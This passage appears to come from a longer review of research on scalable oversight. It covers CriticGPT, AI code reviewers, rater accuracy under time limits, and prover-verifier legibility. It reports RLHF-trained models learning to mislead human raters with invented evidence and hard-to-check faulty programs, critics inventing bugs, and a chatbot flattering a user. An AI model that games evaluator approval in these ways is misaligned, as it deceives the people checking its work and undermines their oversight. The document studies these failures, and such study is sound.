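CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues show these catch rates in a bar chart without printed percentages, but they give one figure in the text for an especially hard subset. They had trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program, and on the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

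On the planted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of over 240 Elo points. The margin was smaller on ChatGPT's own errors:

| Comparison on ChatGPT's own errors | First one preferred | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
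| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval covers about one standard error on each side. A 95% interval is nearly twice as wide, and for CriticGPT against a person it runs from about 58% to 67%. CriticGPT's lead is therefore real, but these figures don't show whether it is larger or smaller than the lead of a person working with CriticGPT.

On natural errors, CriticGPT's results against human reviewers and against ChatGPT are almost identical. If the Elo formula holds, plain ChatGPT and the reviewers would each have won about half of their comparisons with each other, so most of CriticGPT's lead over the reviewers seems to have come from its extra training and search. On the planted bugs, an ordinary chatbot with a suitable prompt was already well ahead of the reviewers.

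The two 63% figures are easy to confuse. The one in the paper's abstract compares CriticGPT with people, while the one in OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), compares CriticGPT with ChatGPT. A second contractor preferred critiques by people with CriticGPT to critiques by people without it in about 60% of comparisons, when 50% would have meant no difference. The announcement describes this as people with CriticGPT outperforming people without it "60% of the time", but heise online's news report, *CriticGPT*, incorrectly says they performed 60 percent better.

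### Why the reviewers missed bugs

The contractors don't seem to have been rushed. They took a median of around fifty minutes per program, and the programs were usually quite short. Haste is a more plausible explanation in other experiments, which have given programmers only ten minutes. The contractors could also run the code and look things up in reference manuals. They could decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time, mostly because the program was broken or the conversation wasn't in English. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

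McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and give three reasons why the contractors missed bugs, in order of importance. The contractors' reviews were shorter than the models' and contained fewer comments. The contractors sometimes lacked domain knowledge, such as how a particular Python library behaves. Some of the bugs were also hard to spot.

Reviewers may have missed some planted bugs because they considered a review finished after finding a different bug. ChatGPT's code may already have had a bug before a contractor added another. A reviewer who found and explained only the original bug would get no credit for the planted one, while a model that listed five problems would have more chances to include it. The researchers didn't test telling contractors to keep looking after the first bug, so we can't tell how many of the missed bugs they would have found. More time alone may not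 have helped, since reviewers already had enough to write more.

The study compared the models with ordinary contractors. The researchers say it is surely possible to find people who could beat the models. But for anyone interested in RLHF labels, ordinary contractors are the right group to test because they supply the labels.

### How the choice of bugs affects the comparison

Keeping only planted bugs that a critic missed at least once in three attempts makes the test harder for models. If a critic has probability *p* of catching a bug on each attempt, the bug passes the filter with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches 95% of the time has a 14% chance of passing, while one that it catches half the time has an 87.5% chance. If contractors planted equal numbers of both kinds, the critic would catch 72.5% of all the bugs but only about 56% of those that pass the filter.

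The filter may have lowered the human score too, since the researchers noticed that it made the bugs harder to find for them as well as for the models. But no bugs were selected for fooling people, so the bias should on balance favor the people. It probably favors them less in the comparison with the final CriticGPT, because the bugs only had to fool earlier models.

CriticGPT had an advantage on this set because it had trained on thousands of comparisons involving bugs planted by the same contractors, and it may have learned what sorts of bugs they tend to plant. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT, without the search, learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among planted bugs. This training can't account for the whole gap between CriticGPT and the contractors, because ChatGPT also beat them without it.

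The set of natural errors favors people more directly, because it contains only errors that a person had already found. If ChatGPT makes 100 mistakes and the first rater notices 40, the set contains only those 40, which a second person is more likely to notice than the other 60. The paper confirms that human critiques were rated complete more often on this set than on the planted bugs, and that its bugs were less severe.

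Both choices therefore put the models at a disadvantage, and they still did better, which makes the result on planted bugs stronger than it first looks. The result on natural errors is harder to interpret because it is a preference, and the researchers warn that style affects preferences and may make the models look better than they are.

### Invented bugs and nitpicks

A reviewer can raise its catch rate by flagging everything. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to include the known bug, and that models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. Human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than those from ChatGPT or CriticGPT. CriticGPT produced fewer of both than ChatGPT, but the researchers still call its rate "quite high". The paper reports these rates and the catch rates only in charts.

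In one sample printed with the paper, CriticGPT's comments on the /safedir function identify the real security flaw but also overstate the danger of opening a file in read mode. In another, CriticGPT comments on a short encryption program, and the paper's caption says at least one of the comments describes an invented bug. A reader needs some knowledge of cryptography to tell which comments are wrong.

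Every program in both sets contained a known bug, so the results don't show how often a critic finds fault with a correct program, which matters for preference pairs. In terms of the earlier conversion, the catch rate gives an idea of *F*, the share of wrong responses accepted, but not of *T*, the share of correct responses accepted.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a critic catches the bug in 80% of wrong programs but also reports a serious bug in 60% of correct ones. If we reject every program in which it reports a bug, then T = 40% and F = 20%, and the score on pairs is 60%. A human reviewer who catches the bug in only 50% of wrong programs but rejects 10% of correct ones has T = 90% and F = 50%, and scores 70%.

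### People working with the critic

The contractors also reviewed some programs with CriticGPT's help. They started with its critique already filled in and could edit, delete or add comments. They often deleted its comments or left them unchanged, and less often added new ones.

Teams of a person and CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. The teams' critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so the person helped mainly by removing some false claims. The teams still invented more bugs than people working alone did. At the same rate of false claims, however, a team caught more bugs than the researchers could get a model alone to catch by adjusting the length bonus.

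McAleese and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary preference labeling. They sampled ChatGPT many times on hard competition problems to get one program that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors were given both programs, with a model's critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed. This time they couldn't run the code. The critiques made no significant difference.

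The researchers suspect the task was too hard for the critic, because finding a correct solution had taken many samples from ChatGPT, while each critique was a single sample from an early critic that didn't use the search. The format may also have hurt. If a critic reports problems in both programs, the contractor still has to work out which complaints are true, and that may be as hard as judging the programs without help.

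This is the only experiment in the paper that scores people on choosing the correct response. It shows that a critic that helps people write better reviews may not help them choose correctly between two programs. It doesn't refute the other results, since the problems were much harder and the critic was weaker.

### Responses that raters had called flawless

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of it wasn't code, so it was outside what CriticGPT had been trained on. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the response again with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of the responses that the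 first had called flawless.

The two percentages may not cover the same kinds of response. The 24% applies only to responses in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% appears to apply to responses rated flawless in general. If the critic reported a problem in half of all the responses, the ones with a confirmed problem would make up 12% of the total. If it reported one in a quarter of them, the figure would be 6%, the same as for a second reading without the critic. Either way, the critic helps reviewers decide what to recheck, since roughly one in four of the responses it flagged had a serious problem.

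This audit had no known answers to check against, so it relied on the contractor's opinion after reading a critique. OpenAI acknowledges in the announcement that people sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing an invented problem. Such mistakes would raise the 24%. The 6% could be too low if the second contractor overlooked the same errors as the first.

### Known bugs in real projects

OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday use as part of Codex, its coding system. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment. The newer reviewer can read a whole project and run code. It works on pull requests, which are proposed changes that other programmers check before merging.

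Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested more recent models on 1,000 pull requests from 98 public projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge. In the rest, reviewers missed the bug and someone found it afterwards. Including these missed bugs partly corrects for the bias in OpenAI's set of natural errors, but the test still leaves out bugs that nobody has ever noticed.

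Each model ranked its comments by severity. Three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) then decided by majority vote whether any comment matched the known bug, so Opus 4.8 had one of the three votes on its own reviews. The table shows how often a model's first comment, or any of its first five, matched the bug.

| Model | Caught before merge: first comment | Caught before merge: first five | Found after merge: first comment | Found after merge: first five | Comments per review |
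|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.4% | 59.1% | 27.0% | 36.4% | 2.1–2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 46.6% | 2.7–2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 65.6% | 29.6% | 49.0% | 2.7–3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.3% | 79.6% | 36.2% | 64.2% | 5.8–6.8 |

Across both halves, the best score rose from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 to 71.9% for Opus 5 between February and July 2026. Some of this gain comes from Opus 5 writing more than twice as many comments. If we count only the first comment, the gain shrinks from 24 points to 6. Opus 5 must still have found real bugs that Opus 4.6 missed, because extra comments wouldn't match so many known bugs by chance. But Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the comments that matched no known bug were correct, so we can't tell from their benchmark whether false alarms also increased.

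The labels are good but imperfect. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the available information, so a perfect reviewer might score somewhat below 100%.

Models did worse on 800 pull requests from two large private codebases, where scores fell by up to 25.5%. Fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, and more of them required knowledge of the project. This resembles the contractors' second difficulty. A model may know a public Python library better than a contractor does, but it can't have learned a company's private conventions from public text. *The Specification as Quality Gate (2026)* describes a small experiment with planted bugs. Claude caught five familiar bugs in every run, but its detection rate for bugs that depended on unstated domain knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%. One of these bugs was a function that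 used the wrong interpolation method for its field. In all five reviews, Claude criticized a sorting assumption instead and declared the function correct.

Models also relied on what programmers wrote about their code. In one of the public projects, a condition didn't work as stated in both a comment and the pull request's description, but every model Yang and colleagues tested approved it. Overall, the models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. Running the program might have settled some of these cases, but only about 8% of the models' steps involved running code.

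### False alarms in later reviewers

When OpenAI built its Codex reviewer, it accepted fewer catches in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If missing a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10, then a comment is worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If missing the bug would waste only 10 minutes, the comment needs a 75% chance. A reviewer following this rule should mention a possible security hole even on fairly weak evidence, but leave out most doubts about minor problems.

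In OpenAI's human evaluation, GPT-5 found many important problems when it could see only the changed lines, but it also raised many false alarms. It found more problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole project and run code. When the reviewer was used at OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and 46% on pull requests written entirely by Codex. These figures are a rough guide to how many comments were correct, since programmers may ignore a real bug or make a harmless change in response to a mistaken comment.

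Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, measured how many bugs AI reviewers caught and what share of their comments were useful, using 174 pull requests that had introduced known bugs into public Python projects. They counted a comment as useful if it identified the bug or made some other valid suggestion. The best systems caught about a third of the bugs. Two of them, built on GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, had almost the same catch rate, but the GPT-5-mini system's share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught only 8.1% of the bugs, but 78% of its comments were useful.

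That third is well below what Yang and colleagues found, even for bugs discovered after the merge. The models were older and the setups differed, so neither number holds for AI review in general.

Noise is also harder to measure than the number of bugs caught. Pereira and colleagues had three AI judges classify the comments, and GPT-5.4 consistently gave higher usefulness scores than the other two. When three expert developers labeled 60 reviews, pairs of experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of them. OpenAI's contractors also had trouble agreeing about nitpicks in 2024. *Vibe Coding (2026)*, a review of AI programming, concludes that AI systems are better at finding bugs than at telling which of their findings are real.

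People could in principle do that sorting. Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in the public projects. Half the bugs were chosen because a human reviewer had caught them, so people account for 50 percentage points of that total by design. The rest comes from the model, which caught 64.2% of the other half. This total holds only if reviewers who see the model's comments still find everything they found without them and recognize every correct comment. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study of expert developers that casts doubt on this. Developers who received model-written reviews shifted their attention to what those reviews mentioned. They reported more minor issues but found no more of the severe ones and saved no time.

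## Judging programs and reading answers under a time limit

OpenAI's contractors spent around fifty minutes on each program and still missed bugs. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) gave people only ten minutes per program and three minutes per question about a long text. They measured how often these raters misjudged the models' responses, trained the models with RLHF, and measured again. The raters made more mistakes after the training, although the models were hardly more accurate.

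### The raters and their tasks

The reading questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words). Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A model picked one of the two and wrote an argument for it. The rater saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was correct.

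At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the whole passage would take about 16 minutes, so a rater could read about a fifth of it. Skimming for the right sentence often isn't enough. *QuALITY* (2021), which introduced the questions, reports that people who answered without a time limit rated 81.3% of the harder questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two of context. These readers' majority answer is the ground truth. They also rated 92.8% of the harder questions as answerable and unambiguous, so bad labels can account for only a small part of the error rates below.

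The programs are solutions to problems from APPS, the collection that Findeis and colleagues also used. A program counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's unit tests, which average 34 per problem. Raters had ten minutes to accept or reject each program, and they could run it and write their own tests.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, for the reading task, and hired 20 for the programs. After a trial round they kept 35 readers and 10 programmers. They dropped people who simply agreed with the model, who seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's verdicts, or who rejected programs after giving them badly formatted input. The remaining readers were all native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. The programmers were mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. Both groups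 were probably more careful than the people a company would hire without such screening.

Correct verdicts paid more. A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, the payment also depended on the rater's stated confidence:

| Verdict on a program | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

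Students earned the most on average by claiming certainty, even when they were purely guessing. A student who thought she had a 75% chance of being right would earn an average of $7 by claiming certainty and $3.50 by reporting 75%. The researchers therefore warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability. They counted "unsure" as a rejection.

### Error rates before and after training

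Llama 2 answered the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. The "task-specific" reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about this kind of question. The "general" one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For the programming model, they used an automatic stand-in for a human rater.

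The raters judged responses to 250 questions from each dataset. They didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| Responses | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |
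| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |

Approval, the share of responses that raters accepted, rose in all three cases, while the share of correct responses barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on reward training, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the general reward.

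On programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4. Approving a program is a mistake only if the program is wrong, so if the share of correct programs stayed the same, practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, the error rate rose much more than approval did, so the readers must also have rejected more of the correct answers.

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. Each comparison had about 100 such questions. If each question got one verdict, the 18-point rise on programs would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

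An error rate also depends on how many of the responses are correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the experiment's code and found that the programming model solved about 35% of the problems before RLHF. Someone who rejected every program without reading it would be wrong about 35% of the time. The students' error rate of 31.3% before RLHF is only slightly better, and their 45.7% after RLHF is clearly worse.

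Converting the results to preference pairs removes this effect. About half of the reading answers were correct, so the readers' score on pairs is 100% minus their error rate. It would fall from 59% to 52% with the general reward and from 57% to about 42% with the task-specific reward. The latter score means that readers accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones after training. For programs, the published rates imply that students accepted roughly 65% of the correct ones before training, which gives a score on pairs of about 68% before training and below 60% after it.

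### How the students checked programs

In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that the students relied heavily on a few simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. They avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers or long strings.

An invented example shows what such tests can miss. The task is to find how many zeros there are at the end of *n*!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Someone submits this program:

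```python
def trailing_zeros(n):
    return n // 5
```

The rater tries *n* = 5. The product is 120, which ends in one zero, and the program returns 1. She then tries *n* = 10. The product is 3,628,800, which ends in two zeros, and the program returns 2, so she accepts the program.

For *n* = 1,000 the program returns 200, but the correct answer is 249. Each zero at the end of *n*! needs a factor of 5, and the program counts one for every multiple of 5. It misses the extra factors in numbers such as 25, which has two, and 125, which has three.

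More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the program is right for every *n* up to 24. The rater chose small numbers because she needed to know the right answer to check the output, and 1,000! has 2,568 digits. She could have written a second program that computes the factorial and counts the zeros, but that takes time, and nothing had made her suspicious.

Raters who test programs in the same way also miss the same errors. In Wen and colleagues' data, different raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only at 0.49 with whether the programs were correct. If the raters had made their mistakes independently, the correlation between two of them would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24.

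### What happens when training rewards approval

The stand-in for a human rater mimicked the students' habit by rewarding a program for passing the problem's two simplest tests, defined as the two that most often passed in the model's early attempts. Its verdicts correlated with the students' at 0.59, so it predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student would.

The faulty solution to the zeros problem above would earn the same reward as a correct one if the two simplest tests used small numbers. Training would then not favor the correct program, and the model could learn to write the faulty one if it were easier to produce.

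A little algebra shows why this matters most for weak models. If a share *c* of the responses is correct, the share that raters approve is

cT + (1 − c)F

Suppose 35% of programs are correct (*c*), and raters accept 65% of correct programs (*T*) and 30% of wrong ones (*F*), which is close to the figures before training. Solving another 10% of the problems raises approval by 3.5 points, while making wrong programs 10 points more likely to pass inspection raises it by 6.5. If raters instead accept 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, solving more problems adds 9 points and making wrong programs more convincing still adds 6.5. Better judging therefore makes improving correctness more rewarding than making wrong programs convincing, although the latter may still be easier for a model.

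Wen and colleagues read the responses that had fooled people. After training, the reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and supported them with more believable evidence, some of it invented. Faulty programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely more on the tests they wrote, but these programs also passed those tests more often.

The team also trained versions of the models with rewards only for correct answers and programs that passed every test. Raters judged the outputs of these versions on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved this time, and the false positive rate rose much less. Because the time limits were the same, this suggests that the imperfect reward caused most of the rise in missed errors.

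Later work found a similar pattern with responses that were misleading but not necessarily false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on tasks that included a simulated marketplace. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to over 80%, while empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and selectively true statements became more common in the marketplace. Lambert cites a deployed system, the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which flattered a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. These cases support the general concern about training on approval, but they don't show how often a rater in a hurry accepts a checkable error.

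### The dispute over the training setup

Wen and colleagues describe their training as standard RLHF and the misleading behavior as an unintended result. Chandna and colleagues dispute this description. They found that neither of the reward models for the reading task had access to the passage. A reward model that is given only a question, two options and an argument can learn which arguments sound plausible, but it cannot check them against the passage.

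The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of the passage, about a tenth of the average length, because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened versions. On those questions, the model in training could only guess an answer and then defend it.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately. They argued that real raters with little time can't check a long text either, and that judges in earlier research had also worked without the full passage. The critics responded that the paper never mentions this choice and that judges in the earlier research had other help deciding whether an argument was true.

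The reply is reasonable as a defense of the reward models, since many people who compare chatbot replies don't check the sources. It is less convincing for the model being trained, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to withhold most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question. The two sides also use "unintended" differently. Wen and colleagues mean that they didn't use prompts, training examples or rewards to steer the model towards misleading people. The critics argue that a model with no way to find the right answer will be pushed towards misleading people anyway.

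Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward. The original setup reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore have contributed too, but the critics didn't test those two changes separately.

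This replication had no human raters, so although the improved model gave far fewer wrong answers, people might still have accepted a large share of them. The critics also didn't repeat the training with the task-specific reward or on programs. For programs, they report that the code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each solution to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense programs that are harder to review. These flaws are less severe than those in the reading task, so the programming result is the stronger evidence that a reward based on weak checks can make errors harder to catch.

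The criticism barely affects the error rates before RLHF, when raters were already wrong on 31–43% of responses. The rates after RLHF also accurately measure how people judged those particular responses, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much ordinary RLHF would raise the error rate.

### How much of the error comes from the time limit

Every rater in the experiment worked under a time limit, so there is no direct measure of the limit's effect. Readers used the full three minutes, and students spent an average of 540 of their 600 seconds on programs written before training and 558 on those written after. The students also wrote slightly more, and more varied, tests for the later programs, so the higher error rate on those programs wasn't due to less effort.

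Readers without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, so the questions are answerable with enough time. But those readers hadn't seen a model's argument for the wrong option. For programs, the fifty-minute reviews at OpenAI suggest that raters would still miss many errors with extra time.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) isolates the effect of time, though on a different task. Participants with enough time were better at evaluating the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources than participants in a hurry. But among those with enough time, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for people without one. According to the paper, these small differences should be interpreted with caution. They raise the possibility that raters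 given more time would spend some of it relying on the model's argument instead of the passage.

The limits of three and ten minutes give raters more time than people often spend on crowdsourced feedback. Wen and colleagues note that such feedback often comes from anonymous, untrained users who spend about a minute on a comparison. Contractors on longer engagements may take much more time, so the error rates may not apply to them.

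The programming results also come from only ten people. Nine of them made more errors after the model's training, but the average increase is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evidence from the 35 readers is stronger (p = 0.003 for both rewards), although the training flaws are worse there.

No AI judge reviewed the same responses, but *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* gives a rough idea of how one might have done. Across five programming languages, GPT-4o accepted 84–90% of correct programs and 37–44% of wrong ones, which converts to 70–75% on pairs. The students came close to that before training, at 68%, but accepted fewer programs of both kinds. Since the programs were different, the gap doesn't show that GPT-4o was the better judge. Comments claiming that the code was correct raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by 9 to 12 points.

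## Checking math solutions: time-limited people and AI judges

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI gave raters 45 seconds to check a model's solution to a grade-school word problem, compared with the three or ten minutes Wen and colleagues allowed. They studied how training changes the *legibility* of solutions, which they measured by how accurately people under time pressure could tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

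Seventy-five paid raters saw one solution at a time and marked it true or false, guessing if time ran out. They couldn't use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet, and the researchers told them they didn't need to solve the problem themselves. Their pay didn't depend on whether they were right, and they never learned how they had done. Nobody worked for more than four hours in total. The researchers dropped four raters who did no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgments, or more than 200 per person.

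For each problem, the raters' task pool held at most one correct and one wrong solution from each version of the model. Kirchner and colleagues left out problems for which 128 attempts were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. This probably removed many of the easiest problems, and it means that T and F come from the same problems. Half of the solutions each rater saw were correct, so a rater's plain accuracy equals her expected score on pairs.

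### One slip and three ways of checking

An invented problem shows what a rater can do in 45 seconds. A school buys 18 boxes of 24 pencils. The teachers take 157 pencils, and five classes share the rest equally. How many pencils does each class get? A model answers:

1. 18 × 24 = 432, so the school has 432 pencils.
2. 432 − 157 = 285, so 285 pencils are left.
3. 285 ÷ 5 = 57, so each class gets 57 pencils.

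The second line is wrong. The difference is 275, and each class gets 55. Whoever did the subtraction borrowed a ten and then forgot to take it away.

A rater who skims the solution sees a multiplication, a subtraction and a division in the right order, and a whole number at the end, so she accepts it. A rough estimate doesn't help much, because 430 − 160 is 270, and a fifth of that is 54, which is close to both 55 and 57.

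A rater who checks each step adds 157 back to 285, gets 442 instead of 432, and knows which line is wrong. Most people can check three short lines this way before time runs out, but probably not fifteen.

A rater who solves the problem on her own gets 55. She knows that one of the two answers is wrong, but she has to go back to the solution to find out which. If she also forgets the borrowed ten, she gets 57 and accepts the solution with extra confidence.

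Checking each step and solving the problem independently catch different errors. If the problem had mentioned 28 boxes and the solution had used 18, every line could be correct arithmetic and the answer would still be wrong. Redoing the sums would miss that, while an independent solution would give 103 pencils per class. If the solution above had a second slip in its last line, 285 ÷ 5 = 55, its final answer would be right by luck. The step-by-step rater would then reject the solution, and the independent solver would accept it.

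Kirchner and colleagues asked raters to judge the whole solution, but they took the ground truth from the final answer alone. A careful rater who rejected a solution for faulty reasoning would therefore be marked wrong if its final answer was correct.

### Correct solutions that were hard to check

In the first experiment, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions got longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still correct.

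Raters judged solutions the model wrote before this training, after 3,000 training steps and after 7,000. They could reliably tell correct from wrong solutions written before training, but they were less accurate on later solutions and took longer to reach a correct verdict. Accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

The paper gives the raters' accuracies only in charts. In its public summary of the work, *prover verifier games improve legibility*, OpenAI reports "nearly twice as many errors" on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Guessing would produce errors half the time, so if the raters did at least that well on the highly optimized solutions, they can't have been wrong on much more than a quarter of the less optimized ones.

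In the previous experiment, Wen and colleagues found that missed errors rose much less when they rewarded correct answers instead of approval. But Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded only correct answers, and their raters still did worse. Although this reward gave the model no reason to mislead anyone, it didn't encourage the model to write readable solutions.

Some of the extra errors may come from the labels. A rater could reasonably call a page of gibberish invalid even if it ends in the right number, and the researchers would count that as a mistake. The time limit also matters more for long solutions, because 45 seconds leaves less time for each line. With five minutes, raters might have avoided some of these errors, at least on solutions that still made sense.

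### Training solutions for a small checker

The second experiment added a small language model, called the *verifier*, that learned to score solutions. It was trained with the same Bradley–Terry penalty as an ordinary reward model, but the known answer determined which of two solutions should score higher, so no rater's mistakes entered the labels. The larger model was then trained to write correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. Kirchner and colleagues repeated this for several rounds, starting both models afresh each time and giving the verifier examples from earlier rounds. They also included deliberately misleading solutions, so that the verifier would learn not to score a solution highly just because it looked convincing.

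The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other attempts at the same problem. Four invented attempts show how it works:

| Final answer | Verifier's score, relative to the average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2.5 | −1 |

The third attempt is correct but gets a lower reward than the second, which is wrong. A correct solution gets no credit for being correct if the verifier can't follow it. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training worked less well with it, and they didn't test it on people.

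Raters became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they could judge the model's solutions about as well as those it wrote before this training, and the model solved many more problems. The method therefore mostly prevented a loss of legibility and didn't make the solutions clearer than they were originally.

Training for legibility also lowered accuracy somewhat. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the model trained this way solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

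Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced nonsense. When the two models were the same size, the solutions were strong but hard to follow, plausibly because a capable verifier doesn't need clear writing. The researchers say they may not have found the best settings for either extreme.

In another version, the researchers rewarded the model only for high verifier scores, whether or not its answers were correct. In a pilot with ten human raters, who had a minute per solution, accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. The raters saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have hidden a real effect.

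Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The rewriting barely changed accuracy, from 57.0% to 56.9%, while their version of the original method reached only 22.3%. They didn't test the rewritten solutions on people, so it's still unknown whether the rewriting helps human raters.

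A rater's accuracy also depends on who wrote the solutions. A company that collects preference data therefore can't assume that raters it measured on one model's output will be as accurate on the next model's, even if the problems stay the same.

### Judges choosing between two solutions

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on pairs of math solutions. The judge read a problem and two worked solutions, then decided whether both were correct, only the first, only the second, or neither. The researchers used eight openly available models as both solvers and judges, which gives 36 combinations of solvers if each model is also paired with itself. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

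The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school problems, also used by Kirchner and colleagues), AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice questions) and MATH (competition problems). The table covers only pairs in which exactly one solution was correct.

| Judge | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 77% | 69% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64% | 57% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52% | 44% | 42% |
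| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 24% | 23% |

These scores are lower than they would be on an ordinary preference pair. The judge doesn't know that exactly one solution is correct, so random guessing scores 25%, and a judge that wrongly accepts both gets no credit. The large judges tended to be lenient, and were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct but did worst when both were wrong. Some of the errors in the table would disappear if the judge had to choose the better solution.

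Averages also don't show how much a judge's accuracy depends on which solver was right. Some judges came close to 100% when the stronger solver had the correct answer, but accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker solver had it. Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges favor stronger models even when those models are wrong.

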